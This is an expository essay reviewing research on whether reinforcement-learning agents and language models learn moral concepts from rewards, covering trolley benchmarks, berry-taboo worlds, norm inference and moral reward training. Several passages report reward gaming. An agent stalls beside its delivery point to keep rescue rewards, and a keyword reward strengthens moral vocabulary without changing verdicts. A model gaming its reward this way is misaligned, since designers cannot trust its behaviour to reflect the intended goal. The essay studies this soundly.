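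Ecoffet and Lehman also tried rescaling each theory's preferences to have the same variance. This produced sensible compromises, but adding an option that both theories ranked last could change the agent's choice. Suppose that diverting a trolley harms one person, doing nothing harms ten, and the designer has 60% credence in utilitarianism. The agent diverts the trolley. If it could also press a button that harms 300 people, the utilitarian scores would cover such a wide range that rescaling would nearly erase the difference between one victim and ten. The agent would then do nothing.

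Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents with different moral rewards in three repeated games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. An agent trained to value equality received

reward = 1 − |own payoff − opponent's payoff| / (own payoff + opponent's payoff)

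A utilitarian agent received the sum of the two payoffs, and a kind agent received 5 whenever it cooperated:

| Agent's move | Opponent's move | Payoffs (agent, opponent) | Equality reward | Utilitarian reward | Kindness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1, 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4, 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 2, 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

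A deontological agent lost 5 points if it defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received 0.

Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated every pairing 100 times. By the end, the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents always cooperated, even with selfish opponents that exploited them every time. Two equality agents defected against each other in half of the runs of the prisoner's dilemma, but slowly became cooperative with longer training. Their formula gives mutual defection the same score as mutual cooperation.

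Three different moral theories therefore produced the same behaviour. The agents could hardly have learned the theories themselves, because they observed only the last pair of moves. With four possible situations and two actions in each, everything an agent learned fits into eight numbers. The deontological reward doesn't explain all of its agent's behaviour either. After an opponent defects, cooperating and defecting both earn 0, yet the agent kept cooperating. Selfish agents also cooperated when it benefited them. In the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation has the highest payoff, more than 55% of their runs against most of the moral agents ended in mutual cooperation.

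### Helping across a desert

A person who volunteers at a charity to impress a date may stop when the date leaves. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, used this example to introduce a test of motive that could apply to both people and machines. They reasoned that someone who helps for a moral reason should be less easily put off by rising costs. But a person may also carry on out of general stubbornness. They therefore require two things before concluding that one individual acts more morally than another:

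1. Rising costs reduce its morally relevant behaviour less.
2. It still adapts to rising costs when its behaviour is morally neutral.

Mao and colleagues built a simulated world modelled on studies of whether toddlers will put down a toy to help an adult. A tall agent and a short agent gather red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and digest either colour, but all fruit looks the same to it. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can pick only from shrubs, and succeeds in just 30% of its attempts. It also can't tell trees from shrubs.

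The tall agent can manage alone, while the short agent often needs help and has to show which fruit it can eat. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to grasp a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it.

Adding a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit made the tall agent give up more meals to help. It could eat well on the red side but found nothing to eat while crossing, so the wider the desert, the more meals it gave up.

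The moral term in its reward was a penalty for getting too far ahead:

reward = fruit eaten now − β × (tall agent's recent total − short agent's recent total)

The penalty applied only when the tall agent was ahead. At every step, the program reduced each recent total by 2.5% and then added any new fruit. The researchers trained one tall agent for each of three values of β, alongside short agents rewarded only for their own fruit.

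These values create very different incentives. Suppose each fruit counts as 1 and the tall agent stays ahead. When the short agent eats a fruit, the gap is smaller by 1 at that step, by 0.975 at the next, by about 0.95 at the one after, and so on. These reductions add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40, so helping the short agent eat one fruit can reduce the tall agent's total penalty by up to 40β if later rewards aren't discounted.

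| Agent | β | Most that one act of helping can save | Behaviour as the desert widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 30 | Helped more than B throughout |
| B | 0.5 | 20 | Helped less than A |
| C | 0.25 | 10 | Stopped helping altogether |

During training the desert had a width of 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15. The researchers then tested the agents with widths of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20, so some deserts were wider than any in training. The network's weights were fixed during testing, but its memory let it adjust its behaviour to the desert it was in. All three agents helped less as the desert widened, in the order shown in the table.

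The results bear only on the first criterion. The researchers never measured how the agents responded to the penalty for a morally neutral task, so they say they cannot draw any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They suspect the agents would have behaved the same way without the short agent, which would suggest general inflexibility.

### From persistence to motive

Even a full test might have measured only the strength of a motive. Psychologists test animals in the same way, for example by requiring a rat to press a lever 2 times for a reward, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, and recording when it gives up. A rat that persists to 32 presses wants the food more than one that stops at 8, but that doesn't make it more virtuous. Agent A had three times as much to gain from helping as agent C, and it gave up more to help. An agent that earned 30 points for every fruit it dropped into an empty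 box might have crossed the same deserts.

The second criterion would rule out stubbornness, but not a generous fee. Three imaginary tall agents show why:

| What moves the agent | The desert widens | A neutral errand becomes more expensive | The short agent already has plenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The short agent should have enough | Keeps helping | Gives up | Stops helping |
| It earns points for each fruit handed over | Keeps helping | Gives up | Keeps handing over fruit |
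| It persists at whatever it has learned to do | Keeps helping | Keeps going | Keeps handing over fruit |

The agent that earns points meets both of Mao and colleagues' criteria. To expose it, an experimenter has to take away the points or change the feature that makes helping worthwhile, as in the last column. Sending the volunteer's date home is such a test, but making the shifts longer is not, because a volunteer who is deeply in love might work very long shifts.

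An agent that refuses to help when helping is hard may still help for the other's sake when it is easier. A tired parent who stops reading to a child after the tenth story, for example, may have read those ten for the child's sake. Agent C's refusal to cross a wide desert shows that it gave helping a low priority, but not that its motive differed from agent A's when it occasionally helped in easier cases.

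### Agents that learn reasons

A designer can teach an agent which facts count as reasons instead of putting a moral quantity into the reward. Dargasz (2025) built such an agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent has to deliver a package to the far shore of a river in a small simulated world with a bridge. People walk around and sometimes fall into the water, and the agent can knock someone off the bridge by bumping into them.

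A program called the moral judge monitors the agent. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a duty to carry out a rescue because someone was in the water. The agent adds this rule to its store of reasons. It learns in the same way not to push people off the bridge, and to put rescue first when the two duties conflict. Separate neural networks, trained on scalar rewards, then learn how to deliver the package, how to carry out a rescue and which moves would push someone in. The agent therefore learns from reward only how to fulfil its duties, and learns what those duties are from the judge's explicit corrections.

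After training, the agent applied the judge's rules correctly, but its networks had learned different versions of the duties:

| Duty | What the judge expected | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Do not push anyone off the bridge | Stay off the bridge while someone is on it, or stop if already there | Walk onto the bridge, but do not bump into anyone |
| Rescue people from the water | Go first to whoever fell in first | Go first to whoever is nearest |

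The rewards explain both differences. The agent lost points only for actually pushing someone, and gained points for a rescue only when nobody was left in the water. The judge's repeated corrections had no effect because they only restated rules the agent already had. So the agent could cite the right duty and still mean something else by it. In one scenario, it pushed a person off the bridge on its way to a rescue, then saved that person first because they were closer.

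Dargasz compared this agent with one that had no list of reasons and learned from a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing, following Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method. In 1,000 test runs, someone fell in during 631 of the reason-based agent's runs, and it rescued someone each time. But it pushed someone off the bridge in all 44 runs in which its duties conflicted. The reward-only agent rescued someone in all 874 of its runs in which someone fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that drowning took long enough for it to wait until the bridge was clear. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait.

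The reward-only agent did better here because it had learned the peculiarities of this world. Dargasz considers this a form of overfitting, since a real robot would not know how long a swimmer could last. In another version of the world, a similar agent was placed beside its delivery point and walked around it, because delivering the package would have ended the run and any chance of a reward for a rescue.

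The reason-based agent's fixed priorities also had a drawback. Dargasz made drowning and pushing probabilistic and tested the agent 1,000 times in the situation where its duties conflicted. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, it completed 761 rescues and pushed the other person into the water 456 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it completed 413 rescues and still pushed someone in 450 times. Its rules depend on whether someone is in the water but not on how likely a rescue is to succeed. Dargasz notes the advantage that a trivial change in the odds cannot suddenly reverse the agent's priorities, but accepts that a large change probably should.

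### MoralityGym

The experiments so far use one or two norms at a time. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 98 tasks, most of them variations on the trolley problem, in which several norms can conflict. An agent on a grid earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 1 point per step and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. It can also pull levers and push people, animals or robots, but the task reward does not depend on what happens to them.

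A separate score measures how well the agent follows a "morality chain", a list of norms in order of priority. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1, and the weights make a small improvement on a higher norm count for more than perfect compliance with all the lower ones. With two norms and the researchers' usual settings,

morality score = (200 × score on the higher norm + score on the lower norm) / 201

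In one task, five people will die if the agent does nothing. It can divert the trolley towards three people, or stop it by pushing one bystander onto the track. The two norms are to avoid harming anyone by pushing them and to minimise deaths. The ranking of the three options depends on which norm comes first:

| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
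|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding personal harm comes first, two more deaths lower the score by only 0.002, so readers can infer little about how many people died from a score close to 1.

Rosen and colleagues trained agents in four ways. One learned from the task reward alone. Another learned from the task reward minus a moral cost, calculated from the norms in the chain. Two more used methods from safety research that maximise the task reward while trying to keep the moral cost below a limit. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks, together with those of an agent that acts at random:

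| Task | Task reward only | Task reward minus moral cost | Constrained policy optimisation | PPO-Lagrangian | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push one person to save others | 0.520 | 0.889 | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| Push, pull a lever or sacrifice itself | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.955 |
| Standard lever problem | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.297 |
| Lever problem with more tracks to manage | 0.042 | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.051 |

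The agent trained with the moral cost subtracted from its reward got the best score in all 14 reported combinations of task and chain. The random agent did better than the one trained on task reward alone in 12 of them, and better than PPO-Lagrangian, which is meant to be a safe method, in 13.

The agent trained only on the task reward protected itself well but did little to protect people. Agents using the two best methods usually satisfied the most important norms, such as protecting people, but neglected the lower ones, including the norm against getting themselves hurt. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking of norms cannot represent a tragic dilemma between equally strong duties.

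A high score in these results does not by itself show that an agent has learned the norm. The random agent scored 0.955, probably because an agent that moves at random seldom pushes anyone. It complied with the norm almost perfectly, but it had no representation of the norm and no motive of any kind.

### The charge of circularity

All these designers had to decide what was moral before training began. Mao and colleagues chose a penalty for having more fruit, and Tennant and colleagues chose 5 points for cooperating. A sceptic can object that such experiments are circular, because the designer defines a moral quantity, trains the agent to maximise it, and then describes the result as moral behaviour. If we renamed the short agent a "battery" and its fruit "charge", the program would run the same way.

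This is a strong objection to any claim that the agents discovered what is right. It is weaker against the claim that they could acquire a moral concept, because teachers normally have a concept before their pupils do. The important question is whether the agents have learned the concept or only how to get a high reward.

The best agent in MoralityGym was trained with a cost function built from the same norms that later determined its score. Its success shows that the training worked and that the formula was learnable, but not whether the agent learned a moral concept. An agent with a real aversion to harming people could have earned the same score as one that had only learned a good route through each grid.

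Defenders of these experiments can reply that new situations may still tell such agents apart. Dargasz's tests are a good illustration. In one version of the river world, people fell in at a spot on the shore, and both kinds of agent learned to save them. Dargasz then moved the dangerous spot to a bridge without retraining the agents:

| Where people fell in | Rescues by the reason-based agent | Rescues by the reward-only agent |
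|---|---|---|
| The shore, as in training | 536 in 537 runs | 877 in 877 runs |
| The bridge | 99 in 396 runs | 61 in 791 runs |

The reason-based agent kept heading for the old spot. The change showed that both agents had mostly learned where to go rather than how to rescue people. They may still have had a concept of rescue, since a lifeguard can know that someone is drowning but search in the wrong place. The reason-based agent still correctly concluded from its rule that it had to make a rescue. Training a new rescue network solved its problem, while the reward-only agent needed new reward weights and complete retraining.

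New situations could also distinguish between Tennant and colleagues' identical cooperators. Suppose that cooperating now lowers an agent's own payoff by 3 and raises its opponent's by only 1. The total payoff falls by 2, so the utilitarian reward favours defecting, while the kindness reward still gives 5 for cooperating. The original agents could not respond to this change without further training, because they never observed the payoffs. If an agent did observe them, its choice could show whether it had learned to value the total payoff or cooperation itself.

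Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, want to make such tests the main way of judging moral agents. They argue that designers should treat ethics as a set of stable dispositions, like the virtues in Aristotle's ethics, and not as compliance with rules or a high return. A virtuous agent stays honest when its incentives, partners or surroundings change. They propose measuring this with a retention ratio:

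retention = trait score after the change / trait score before it

If a robot tells the truth 90% of the time, and 72% of the time once lying becomes profitable, its retention is 0.8. High retention can be misleading, since a robot that tells the truth 10% of the time both before and after the change has a perfect retention of 1. A network that can no longer learn may also score well out of habit, like the courier robot that kept delivering parcels after its rewards stopped. Some changes should also alter behaviour. A tall agent that keeps bringing fruit to a partner with plenty has high retention, but it isn't responding to what the partner needs.

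To produce stable dispositions, Ghasemi and Crowley propose methods such as learning from imperfect role models and penalising an agent for departing from a template of virtuous behaviour. In an earlier experiment they describe, agents in a simple role-playing game chose the honest action more often as the weight on such a penalty increased. Someone still has to write the template, and Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether all these methods end up reducing ethics to a single scalar reward again.

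New situations are most informative when the designer's formula and the moral norm call for different actions. Mao and colleagues' wide deserts were new, but both the formula and the norm still favoured helping. The two would differ if the short agent were hungry and the tall agent could close the gap at less loss to itself by leaving its own fruit uneaten than by crossing the desert to help. The formula rewards leaving the fruit, though this feeds nobody. An agent that crossed the desert anyway would have learned something that the formula does not contain.

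Dargasz's experiment includes a disagreement of this kind, because the judge's understanding of rescue differed from what the agent was rewarded for. The agent went to the nearest person first, as the reward favoured. The sceptic would predict this, and it is unsurprising because the network could learn what a rescue was only from the reward.

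## Simulated agents that learn norms from punishment

Designers can leave morality out of the reward formula and let other agents supply the norms. In the simplest experiments of this kind, an agent loses points when others punish it, and has to work out which of its actions they were punishing.

### The poisonous berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated world in which agents, each a neural network, forage for berries. The agents start with random weights, see only coloured pixels and have no built-in idea of a rule or a punishment. Each population has 12 agents, and eight of them take part in each 1,000-step episode.

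An agent earns 4 points for each berry it eats. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act. After that, each berry earns only 1 point, so an agent that would have eaten 50 more berries loses 150 points. By the time the poison acts, the agent has eaten many other berries, so the loss is hard to trace to the pink one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Agents can also fire a punishing beam at one another. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though not in its own, and stays marked until someone punishes it:

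| Event | Agent that acts | Agent it hits | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry while healthy | +4 | – | +4 |
| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Punishes a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The researchers compared populations with no taboos, with a taboo on the poisonous pink berry, and with both that taboo and one on a harmless teal berry. Agents learned to avoid the poison only in populations with a taboo, because a 35-point punishment soon after eating is much easier to trace to the berry than the poison's effects are. These populations also ended up with more points in total, even counting the points lost through punishment.

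During the middle of training, groups with both taboos earned more than groups with one, even though the second taboo protects nobody and each punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and ran 15 populations in each condition. Based on their test statistics, the gap was about 1.4 times the typical variation between populations in the fourth period, 1.2 times in the fifth and 0.9 times in the sixth. These are large effects, though the last is not significant after correction for testing ten periods.

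The researchers attribute the benefit of a second taboo to the order in which agents learn. Agents first stop punishing unmarked agents, then get better at catching marked ones, and only then learn to avoid taboo berries. Chasing a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. Better enforcement then makes punishment quicker and more certain, which helps agents learn what to avoid. In populations with one taboo, more punishment early in training correlated with less poisoning later (−0.79). The correlation was weaker with two taboos (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

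The designers still chose the taboos and gave agents 15 points for enforcing them, so the experiment doesn't explain how such norms arise. The reward could come from a metanorm, which *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes as a norm about responding to violations, such as punishing those who fail to punish. Köster and colleagues expect their agents would learn to enforce such a norm too if the environment marked agents who left a violator unpunished.

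### Obeying a rule that protects nobody

The teal berry makes nobody ill, so an agent could not have learned to avoid it by learning which berries are harmful. In that sense, the rule against it is not about pleasure or pain. But the agent may represent the teal berry only as one that tends to bring it a 35-point penalty, which is a concept based on self-interest.

In a test that seems relevant here, Köster and colleagues froze the agents' weights and gave each agent 30 steps in a room that was empty except for one berry. Agents trained with the second taboo still tended to avoid the teal berry, even though nobody was there to punish them.

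This resembles keeping the promise that nobody will check, but an agent that cared only about its own points might do the same. In training, each agent could see less than half of the world at once, and its mark lasted until another agent punished it, so eating a taboo berry alone was never safe. The agents also had no chance to learn that an empty room was different. The researchers could run Slote's extinction test by disabling the beams and letting training continue. The agents would probably start eating teal berries again, but this would show only what had kept them from eating the berries before.

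The agents' enforcement is also weak evidence that they have the concept of a taboo. An agent can punish violators by recognising their colour, without knowing what they did to acquire it. It could therefore avoid teal berries and punish marked agents without connecting the two. Researchers could test for a connection by letting an agent watch another eat a teal berry without changing colour, and checking whether the observer's network responds as it does to a marked agent.

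### Learning what the group punishes

In the berry world, the environment decides what counts as a violation. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left this to the agents. Each of their agents has a classifier, a network that estimates how likely the group is to punish what another agent has been doing. It learns from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did. The agent's reward then includes a term for punishing as the group does:

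- +α if it zaps an agent and the classifier puts the chance of punishment at 50% or more
- −β if it zaps an agent and the classifier puts the chance below 50%
- 0 if it does not zap anyone

In the main experiments β was twice α, so punishing the wrong agent cost more than punishing the right one earned.

In one game, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half get twice as much from green, and all would rather eat than plant. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single colour and earned more on average than groups without it. Both sets of groups did about the same amount of zapping, so the improvement came from how the agents used zapping.

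Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred to red or green. If, early in training, agents happen to punish those who don't plant blue, the classifiers learn to predict that punishment, and the extra reward encourages more of it.

These agents represent approved and disapproved behaviour in a way that applies to others and is separate from their own score. But this representation only predicts what the group punishes, like an anthropologist's knowledge of a taboo she does not share. The agent cannot represent the group as mistaken, because its classifier learns only from the group's punishments. The agent earns a reward for punishing violators, but only the threat of punishment discourages it from violating the norm itself. It could therefore earn a high score by punishing idlers and idling whenever no other agent was close enough to zap it.

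### Inferring norms without punishment

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn norms by watching what others do, without any punishment. They define a norm-augmented Markov game, which starts from an ordinary Markov game, an environment where several agents act at once and each has its own reward. It adds a set of possible norms, each of which labels an agent's history as compliant or as a violation. Each agent assigns every norm a probability of being in force and a cost for violating it:

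augmented reward = ordinary reward − sum of (probability × cost) over the norms the agent violates

Suppose an apple in someone else's territory is worth 1 point, and an agent loses 5 points for violating a norm against taking it. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the norm exists, its expected loss is 0.5 points, so it takes the apple. At 30%, the expected loss is 1.5 points, so it leaves the apple alone. In their simulations, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used simpler methods, such as having an agent obey any norm whose probability passed a threshold.

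To estimate these probabilities, each agent assumes that the others know the norms and generally follow them while pursuing their own rewards. Suppose agents would take a nearby apple 80% of the time without the norm and 10% of the time with it. Seeing an agent walk past the apple multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After three such observations, a probability of 5% rises to about 83%. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly suggests that agents could identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain.

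In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and had to pick these out of 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, while learning from punishment takes millions of steps. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it sometimes inferred a nonexistent rule against moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the others cleaned the river before it got that bad. It also tended to miss a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner, because the farmer often failed to catch the cleaner.

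Three agents that started with no shared norms also came to share some, many as pointless as the teal taboo. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to the built-in penalty for violations, which can stabilise useless norms.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's framework separates learning a norm from being motivated to follow it. If a designer set an agent's violation costs to 0, the agent could learn the same norms from the same observations and ignore them all. They point out that a sanction provides both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey it. In the berry world, a single loss of 35 points has to provide both.

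However, the designers supply the candidate norms, the distinction between prohibitions and obligations, and the penalty for violations, so reward does not teach the agents what a norm is or make them care about it. The experiments are much better evidence that agents can learn norms from observation than that they can learn norms from a scalar reward.

### Newcomers in 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, test whether a newcomer can learn a hidden norm from both behaviour and sanctions. The newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café or clothes shop, where everyone is subject to one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by a particular door or queueing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everybody can see, and the newcomer also loses points for its own violations. After 200 steps of learning, language models have to use their final belief about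 the norm in new episodes. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes two errands without a violation:

| Newcomer | Success in a familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best network trained from scratch | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
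| People (best result for each of 25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The networks trained from scratch had a million steps of reinforcement learning on each norm. The best one learned some rules about where it could go but none about queues. Another completed all its errands when violations and collisions weren't penalized, but only 10.7% when they were. Penalties can evidently stop an agent from completing its errands without teaching it the norm.

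Language models have already learned from text what a rule is, so they only have to identify which rule applies. They learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from watching agents comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly concluded that it had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It observed others make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but revised this conclusion only after it was penalized itself. Li and colleagues also trained a small model with reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate on unfamiliar norms from 0% to at most 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

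An agent may understand a sanction and still have no motive to change its behavior. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a language-model agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and went on committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict.

### A moral wrong or a breach of custom

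None of these experiments shows that an agent can tell a moral wrong from a breach of custom, as the children in Turiel's studies did with hitting and wearing pyjamas. Eating a pink berry harms only the eater, so it is imprudent rather than wrong. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier predicts only whether the group will punish an act, and NormGym's norms are arbitrary by design. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents would lose confidence even in a norm against theft if everyone else started stealing.

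An extended berry world could test for the distinction. Suppose eating a purple berry does not affect the eater but makes a neighbour visibly ill, so the neighbour's later berries earn 1 point instead of 4. Purple and teal berries are both taboo, with the same penalty and chance of punishment. The agents also watch others break an unrelated rule under two signals. When a white flag is up, the rule is suspended and nobody gets marked. When a grey light is on, violators still get marked but the punishing beams do not work.

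The experimenters then freeze the weights and show these signals beside the berries for the first time. They also add an orange berry that has never been taboo, after letting the agent see it make others ill. Different things that the agent might have learned lead to different choices:

| What the agent has learned | Purple, white flag | Teal, white flag | Teal, grey light | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
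| Avoid punishment | Eats | Eats | Eats | Eats |
| Avoid certain colours | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Eats |
| Follow customs while they are in force | Eats | Eats | Leaves it | Eats |
| Follow customs, and never harm others | Leaves it | Eats | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The experimenters should swap the roles of purple and teal in half of the populations to rule out an effect of colour. They could also vary the chance of punishment, since *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes measuring intrinsic motivation by how little compliance depends on outside reward. Eating a taboo berry earns 4 points but risks a 35-point penalty, so an agent that counted only these points would eat it whenever the chance of punishment was below about 11%.

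Köster and colleagues' agents would probably match one of the first two rows, because their reward gives them no reason to treat harming a neighbour differently from breaking a custom. Training in many communities might change this if the harmless taboos varied but every community punished harm. Harm would then reliably predict punishment, so an agent might leave the orange berry alone. But an agent that cared about harm only as a sign of punishment would still eat the purple berry under the white flag.

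## Language models trained on moral rewards

Unlike the agents in the berry world, a language model is trained on many descriptions of harm, promises and fairness before it receives any reward. If a moral reward then changes its behaviour, the model may have learned a new concept, or the reward may only have strengthened one it already had.

Reward training makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely, so it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts before this training, and the program samples four answers, the chance that at least one is right and can be rewarded is about 0.4%. If the model gives the right answer one time in four, the chance is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

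*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) surveys a long dispute over whether reward training gives a model new abilities. Some researchers argue that it only makes a model more efficient at producing what it already could, and cite a proof that these methods make no progress if the model never gets a right answer before reward training. Others find that trained models do better on complex tasks, though not on simple ones. The survey concludes that reward training mainly selects among existing abilities, but may produce new behaviour on problems that the model can almost solve.

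### Training on the verdicts of a theory

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to follow a chosen ethical theory. They started with 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, who asks what an act would show about one's character. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian verdict was to kill him, and the other two were to refuse.

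An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. They first trained the model to imitate worked examples from all three theories, so that it would write out its reasoning in a set format. Then they trained a separate copy for each theory with

reward = verdict score + keyword score

The verdict score is +3 if the model picks an act the theory favours, −1 if it picks one the theory opposes, and −3 if its choice is unclear. The keyword score is 0.3 for each word in the reasoning that appears on a list for that theory, up to a total of 2.

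The training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples four answers to a dilemma and compares each reward with the average of the four. The copy trained on deontology might answer the soldier's dilemma like this:

| Answer | Verdict score | Keyword score | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to kill, with four keywords | 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 | +2.9 |
| Refuses to kill, with no keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 | +1.7 |
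| Kills, with seven keywords | −1 | 2 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Unclear, with no keywords | −3 | 0 | −3 | −4.3 |

Training makes the first two answers more likely and the others less likely. An and Du capped the keyword score so that the right vocabulary could never make up for the wrong verdict. But if all four answers reach the same verdict, such as killing the enemy, only the keywords distinguish them, so training still strengthens whichever uses the most deontological vocabulary. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) discusses a more demanding way to score reasoning, in which experts write criteria for each dilemma covering the considerations and trade-offs an answer should address.

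Some evidence suggests that feedback can change a model's moral vocabulary without changing how well it reasons. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. A version of Qwen3 tuned for coding, which had received much less moral feedback than general-purpose versions, used fewer moral words and scored lower, though its underlying abilities were comparable. The paper acknowledges that its argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what feedback training rewards.

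An and Du tested each copy on the 50 new dilemmas with a prompt that did not mention any theory. The table gives the best result for each copy:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian verdicts | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological verdicts | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
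| Trained on virtue verdicts | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450. An and Du calculate how often the model agrees with each theory, then apply a formula that makes the three scores add up to 1 and can greatly magnify small differences. The scores are therefore not percentages of dilemmas. With one setting of the formula, a model that agreed with virtue ethics 60% of the time and with each of the other two theories 50% of the time would score 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, which is close to the top row.

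The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell. An and Du picked the best point in training by its results on the test dilemmas, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The virtue ethics score never rose above its starting value. An and Du suggest that the model already favoured virtue ethics, but this can't be the whole explanation, since a score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve.

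The model applied what it had learned to dilemmas it had not seen, so it had not just memorised verdicts. But 119 two-way verdicts carry at most 119 bits. That may be enough to select a theory the model already knows from text, but it is far too little to specify one from scratch. The results are therefore good evidence that reward can lead a model to use a moral theory it already knows, but weak evidence that reward can teach it a new one.

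### From games to other situations

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a language model to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using deontological and utilitarian rewards like those they had given simpler agents. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn selfish play it had learned in earlier training.

The trained models carried their behaviour over to four other games, but not always appropriately. The utilitarian model cooperated even where this did not maximise the total payoff, so it seems to have learned simply to cooperate. Swapping the labels of the two actions also changed the models' behaviour, so they had partly learned to produce a particular label.

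Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, repeated this training with larger models and tested their moral judgement on 200 questions from ETHICS, a standard benchmark. The score of the largest model, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. Its answers were still readable, so the drop came from changed judgements. A smaller Gemma 2 improved by about two points, and a Llama model's score hardly changed. Rewarding a model for playing a game morally can evidently make it worse at recognising wrongs elsewhere.

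*Pedagogical Games* (2026) found more encouraging transfer after training a model on games described only in numbers, with no moral language. Harmful actions fell by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments, but only after training on public goods games, in which players pay into a pot that grows and is then divided equally. The group does best if everyone pays, but each player gains by keeping their money. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not transfer, and the games also had to suit the model's ability.

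A table of payoffs contains no information about what harm looks like in another setting, so a network trained only on these games could not have recognised harm there. The transfer must have relied on something the model already knew, perhaps an association between sharing in a game and being considerate in general. We would expect this if the reward strengthened an existing disposition.

Training without any reward can have a similar effect. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o to imitate the best strategies for two imaginary players. One cares only about its own payoff. The other, which economists call *homo moralis*, also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. In a simple two-player game, its utility is

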